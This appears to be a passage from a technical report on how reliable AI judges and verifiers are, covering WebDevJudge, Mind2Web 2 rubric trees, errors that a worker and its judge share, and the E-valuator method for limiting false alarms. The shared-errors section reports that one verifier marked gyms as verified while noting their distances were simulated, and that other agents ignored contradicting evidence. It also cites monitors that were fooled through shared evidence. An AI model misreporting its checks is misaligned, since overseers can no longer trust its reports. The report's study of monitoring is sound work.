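| A fault that fails all ten checks on 2% of sites, and independent errors otherwise | 28% |
| One shared fault behind every error | 5% |
| Failed checks repeated, independent errors | 2.5% |
| Failed checks repeated, with half failing again | 22% |

When false alarms share a cause, they fall on the same few sites, so fewer sites are wrongly rejected. For example, a page that loads badly might fail all ten checks. But repeating a check then helps less, as with the second check described earlier. An agent that overlooked a button because it was small and grey may well overlook it again.

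UI-TARS wrongly rejected 30% of the tasks that worked. At that rate, and with independent errors, a judge that required ten interactions to pass would reject 97% of fully working sites. The WebDevJudge pipeline avoids this by adding up the requirements that pass, so a wrong rejection lowers a site's score by a few points instead of failing the whole site. When two sites are compared, some wrong rejections cancel out if they are equally common on both.

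Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When the unaided judges in WebDevJudge compared sites side by side, any two of them generally gave the same verdict on more than 75% of pairs. Two judges that were each right 70% of the time and whose errors were independent would agree on at most 58%. The judges therefore share many of their errors, including their failure to recognise ties, and a majority vote would correct fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. Asking the same judge twice did not help. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each pair again with the sites in reverse order, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, agreement fell from 70.3% to 68.3%.

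### Rubric trees that stop after a critical failure

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes a staged judge whose individual checks were almost always right. The judge grades search agents' reports on 130 tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture that meet certain requirements and a budget. One language-model tool extracts names, prices and links from the report. Another checks single claims, often against the text and a screenshot of the cited page.

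Each task has its own rubric tree, in which simple checks feed into broader ones. The trees average 34 simple checks, and the largest has 357. Some checks are critical, meaning that the broader check above them can't pass without them. The score of a broader check is:

```
0                                    if any critical check below it falls short
the average of the non-critical ones if there are any
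1                                    otherwise
```

A report can therefore earn partial credit for finding four of the five pieces of furniture, but a wardrobe that breaks one of its requirements earns nothing. Some checks also run in order. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the judge doesn't check the address when the report has the wrong paper.

Skipping these checks saves time and doesn't change the score, because work that follows a critical failure can't earn credit. But if the first check was wrong, skipping the rest removes a chance to catch the mistake. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects the right paper might have found it listed on the author's page if it had gone on to check the email address.

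The structure also determines how much a small error rate matters. Suppose a report has five correct items, each with four critical checks, and each check wrongly fails 1% of the time. Each item then loses its credit 4% of the time, so the average score is still 96%. But a perfect score requires all 20 checks to pass, so the report loses it 18% of the time. If a critical check on the total budget wrongly fails, the report's score drops to zero.

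To measure the judge's accuracy, someone who had not helped build it repeated 720 simple checks on 30 reports and disagreed with it on 35 checks. This person and one of the developers then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to human error, 7 to the judge and 1 to contradictory sources. The judge's 7 errors in 720 checks give an accuracy of 99.03%.

The 99% figure is for single checks, and the developers had switched off the skipping for this test. The 30 reports averaged 24 checks each. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, 21% of reports that long would contain at least one wrong check, and at the average of 34 checks, 28% would. The real share may be lower, because four of the seven errors had the same cause: the judge could not read relevant text in a collapsed section. The 99% may also be slightly too high, because the review covered only disagreements, so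 any mistake that the person and the judge both made counted as a correct verdict.

The result can't be compared directly with the 60.6% for the website pipeline, which measures preferences between whole sites, but the two judges differ in ways that probably matter. People corrected every Mind2Web 2 rubric and its checking program, tested them on real reports, and corrected them again, which left few planning errors. The judge also read saved copies of the pages and did not have to click through them. But writing the tasks and their checking programs took people at least 1,000 hours.

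### Errors shared by the worker and the judge

Careful rubrics don't help when the evidence is wrong. Mind2Web 2's judge treats the pages a report cites as accurate. In the disagreement over contradictory sources, a report gave the year as 2016 and cited one page with that year and another with 2017. The judge accepted 2016 because its rules require only one supporting page. If that page was wrong, both the agent and the judge relied on a false date.

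Wang and colleagues use the same situation, a worker and a judge that agree because both rely on one stale source, to explain why a judge's overall accuracy can mislead. The chance of a false acceptance is:

```
P(worker is wrong) × P(judge accepts, given that the worker is wrong)
```

Suppose the worker is wrong 20% of the time and the judge normally accepts 10% of wrong answers. False acceptances then make up 2% of all cases. But suppose half of the worker's errors come from an outdated page that the judge also consults, and the judge accepts all of those. It then accepts 55% of wrong answers, and false acceptances rise to 11% of all cases. Requiring approval from a second judge that reads the same page would lower this only to about 10%, even if its other errors were independent, so giving the first judge a different source would help more.

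Using a different source may also prevent false rejections. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

A worker and a judge can share a model or a misunderstanding of the task, as well as a source. In RSure-Agent they are the same model, and many wrong tool outputs still reached the answer after checking. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions, and found that a verifier had approved something wrong in 44 of them. In six of those 44, the error began when one agent passed another a garbled version of the task. A verifier that receives the same garbled task can approve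 a good answer to the wrong question, just as a summariser can correctly add up scores based on a poor plan.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem. None of the 34 recorded responses fully removed the error.

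Claude produced these figures by reading and labelling each run, and no person has checked a sample of its labels. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to correct themselves. Claude estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the failures, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the tasks with such a judge.

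### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

Some judges score an agent's work after every step and stop it if the score drops too low. Each step adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the ten checks above. To keep the overall rate at 5% over ten independent checks, each check's false alarm rate could be at most about 0.5%. Real checks are rarely independent, and nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will take.

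*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit for the whole run instead of for each step. It works with any judge that gives a score after each step, and it needs a set of past runs with known outcomes.

1. Part of this set is used to estimate, at each step *t*, how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

```
M_t = P(scores up to step t | run fails) / P(scores up to step t | run succeeds)
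```

2. For each successful run in the rest of the set, the method records the highest value that M reached at any step.
3. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that only the permitted share of successful runs would ever cross it, with a margin for the limited number of examples.

M is the same kind of ratio as in Bayes' rule. Because the threshold depends on the highest value in each run, it allows for repeated checks and for errors that occur together. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm, the margin requires at least 59 successful runs for the last two steps.

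Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on maths problems and on questions from several fields. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with the permitted false alarm rate set at 40%. The first method raised an alarm whenever the judge's estimate of success fell below 40%. The second applied steps 2 and 3 to the judge's own scores, without calculating M.

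| Method | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's scores, threshold set on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The fixed cut-off exceeded the limit by 20 points. Setting the threshold on whole runs met the limit but missed most failures. E-valuator also met the limit and caught nearly as many failures as the fixed cut-off, because M uses the whole sequence of scores. Even so, it wrongly flagged almost a third of the successful runs. The method controls the rate of false alarms, but a poor judge will still miss many failures when the limit is strict.

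Sadhuka and colleagues did not test this method on websites, but a developer could use it to set a pass mark for a clicking agent. The developer would run the agent on sites known to work and record how many requirements it wrongly marked as failed on each. At UI-TARS's error rate, a working site would fail about 3 of its 11 interaction requirements on average, so a pass mark of 11 out of 11 would be too strict. The guarantee holds only while new sites resemble the ones used to set the pass mark. It also depends on the labels for those sites. If the labels came from the same faulty source that the judge uses, the developer would count some of the judge's mistakes as correct verdicts when setting the pass mark.
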